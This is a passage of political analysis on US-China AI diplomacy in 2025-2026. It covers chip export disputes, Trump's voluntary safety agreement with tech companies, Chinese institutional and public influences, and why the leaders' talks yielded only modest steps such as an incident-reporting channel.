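The people who wanted a harder line on China had better access. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to Chinese buyers. The next month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill sponsored by Brian Mast, a Republican, that would let Congress block such sales, although David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it. Committee members can threaten to block chip sales that a president might offer Xi, though they can't stop the two from talking.

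Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Nvidia was in a weak position to object because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent had spoken openly of the Treasury's differences with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over chips. After Shenzhen he played them down and said everyone was following Trump's instructions.

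The meeting went ahead despite the curbs, which mainly affected what the two sides could trade. At Bonn, governments exchanged commitments on oil prices and economic stimulus. In a similar bargain over AI safety, the most obvious American concession would be chips. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends leaving export controls out of the dialogue so that technical experts can make progress on shared risks. Leaving them out makes a small agreement easier but a large one harder, because China gets nothing in return for accepting limits it dislikes.

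China may also want American chips less than it used to. Bessent said Chinese firms had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply. If he is right, Trump could not have gotten much from China in exchange for chips, even if Congress had let him offer them.

Republicans also disagree about domestic AI policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after Republican senators and governors objected to the ban. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) contrasts Senator Josh Hawley's plan to make AI companies liable for harm with Senator Ted Cruz's plan to let them apply for exemptions from regulation.

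A Republican who wants strict rules may still reject a deal with Beijing. Hawley supports AI safety laws at home, but in January 2025 he introduced a bill to ban AI trade and joint research with China, so he would probably oppose a treaty. The polls show a similar gap between support for safety rules and willingness to give up American control.

Farmers had two advantages over AI campaigners. They wanted something specific that Xi could grant, and Trump had seen what happened when they were unhappy. Democrats had just won control of Congress in the midterms, and Republicans had suffered notable losses in farm states. At the start of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said in front of reporters that he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that a farm deal would be easier than one on AI and could help Trump at home.

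### The company agreement of 29 September

Four days after Xi's visit to the White House, Trump signed an agreement with technology companies to create voluntary safety rules, including measures on cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The agreement needed the companies' consent, as the Seoul pledges did, but no legislature had to approve it.

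The agreement could be a response to public concern. It came during the surge of attention to AI, and a president who had been mocking the warnings signed a document about safety. Cyberattacks and engineered diseases are also among the dangers researchers talk about most.

It could equally be a way to relieve that concern without accepting binding rules. Days earlier Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails, and seven weeks later he said he would not allow strong regulation. In the electricity pledge, companies had likewise promised to deal with a complaint that politicians might otherwise have dealt with by law. A voluntary agreement lets a president do much as Reagan did when he adopted the language of the nuclear freeze campaign but refused the freeze.

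These readings differ more over what should happen next than over Trump's motive. A president who wanted to meet public demands would probably follow the promises with a law or outside inspection. Biden's administration obtained voluntary promises from seven companies in July 2023 and three months later ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump's statements in Shenzhen suggest he won't take a similar step, so the evidence so far favours the reading that the promises were meant to relieve public pressure.

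Alternatively, the agreement may simply have put an existing policy in writing. Bessent said in May that everything the companies had done with the government on safety had been voluntary, and that he was satisfied with that. The companies also had reasons to want the agreement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could discuss safety, and the subscribers' lawsuit had made such discussions riskier. A government-backed agreement is easier to defend than a private one, although a president's signature does not by itself exempt companies from antitrust law.

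The agreement gave American officials safety practices to discuss with China without waiting for Congress, but it left the United States unable to promise that its companies would follow them. Jiang Tianjiao, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that many Chinese security and defence scholars already regarded American safety talks as a trap. They pointed to Trump's loosening of AI rules at home as proof, according to Newstimes' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). So loosening the rules, which pleased American companies, made it harder for Chinese supporters of cooperation to argue their case.

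### Whose approval Chinese leaders need

Xi faced neither an election nor a hostile legislature. He leads the Communist Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, so a promise about military AI needs the consent of institutions he heads. He has also removed several of the commission's generals in recent years, which makes open resistance from the others unlikely. Officers could still interpret a vague promise narrowly, and foreigners would have trouble finding out.

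The ministries matter more for the details. In 2024 the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese team, with support from agencies responsible for technology, industry, economic planning and the internet. Geopolitechs concluded that Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington. In September 2026 the AI discussions took place alongside the trade talks, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered them together. Trade officials are likely to judge an AI proposal partly by how it affects the rest of the relationship.

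Chinese experts can influence these officials through universities and government institutes. Most of the advice visible abroad favours small steps. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggested joint exercises, technical exchanges and a channel for reporting incidents. The channel later became policy, although American officials had been exploring the same idea since May. Jiang's sceptical colleagues in the defence community also have a natural audience and are probably the nearest Chinese equivalent of the American opponents of chip sales.

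Ordinary people in China have fewer ways to be heard. Demonstrations legally need police permission, which the authorities rarely give, and censors remove calls to demonstrate. Foreign organisations must register with the police and work under an official sponsor. A Chinese branch of a campaign for an AI treaty could therefore hardly organise a march without the state's approval, and foreigners would learn more about the government's wishes than the public's from an approved march.

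The leadership still tracks public opinion through online monitoring, complaints to local governments and internal reports by state journalists. Public anger has affected AI policy when it was aimed at companies. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders to break traffic laws to meet their deadlines. The article caused an outcry, and since March 2022 national rules have required companies that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. The government was already tightening its control of technology companies, so the outcry suited its plans.

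Protest can occasionally force a faster change. In late November 2022, people in several Chinese cities demonstrated against the country's strict Covid controls, and within two weeks the government dropped most of them. The protests were only part of the reason, since the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering. Lockdowns directly affected hundreds of millions of people. An international agreement on AI doesn't affect anyone's daily life in this way, and no comparable movement has formed around one.

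Chinese state media also worked to make the talks acceptable by presenting them as a sign of Chinese strength. Before the September summit, they and other commentators said that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). This story makes it easier for Xi to attend and sign something modest, but it would make a large concession harder to explain, because a country that is winning should not need to give much away.

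### Why the results were so narrow

Public pressure explains little of the content of the talks. The best evidence that it had an effect is the change in Trump's position between September and November. He was reluctant about guardrails in September, but after the marches and a heavy election defeat, he welcomed "minimal" ones in November, without defining the term. However, he had said almost the same thing in May, before either event.

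Military self-interest fits the results better than public pressure does. Neither country wants a malfunctioning system to start a war, or a software failure to be mistaken for an attack, and a channel for incidents reduces those dangers without weakening either side. Werbach argues that neither is likely to give up AI tools that are useful to its armed forces or spies, such as those for cyberattacks, and the two governments announced no limits on such tools. But self-interest doesn't explain the timing of the military pledge, because in February both countries had declined to sign principles on military AI in Spain that included human responsibility for weapons. They may have found a private understanding between their presidents more acceptable than a text written with 83 other governments present, or the change may have been smaller than Bessent made it sound.

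Trade bargaining helps explain why the presidents kept returning to AI. Both wanted to extend a tariff truce, and officials need results to announce from a series of summits. A dialogue and a telephone line are easy to agree to. However, there is no evidence that either side gave up anything on AI in return for soybeans, coal or lower tariffs, and the exclusion of chips removed the most plausible trade.

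The leaders' own views best explain what is missing. Trump sees AI as a race that the United States is winning, and his chief negotiator, Bessent, agrees. Bessent said in June that the biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and in September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Some of this was probably meant to protect the talks from critics at home. But an administration that believes these claims has little reason to slow its own companies in exchange for Chinese promises it cannot check.

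Xi's position on binding rules is less clear than Trump's, because Trump refused them first and Xi never had to reveal whether he would accept them. Xi calls for human control and a central role for the United Nations, and his government regulates AI at home more than Trump's does. But he has not publicly offered to let foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories.

American voters might well accept more in an AI agreement than Trump does, since most want stronger safety rules. He can limit an agreement by refusing terms they would support, as Wilson did with the Treaty of Versailles. Trump can do this more easily because he does not have to put anything to a vote.

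The fourth meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that American officials had cut back the agenda and were treating the summit as a backdrop for the two presidents. AI will compete for their time with the unfinished tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, a week after the new Democratic majorities take their seats in Congress.
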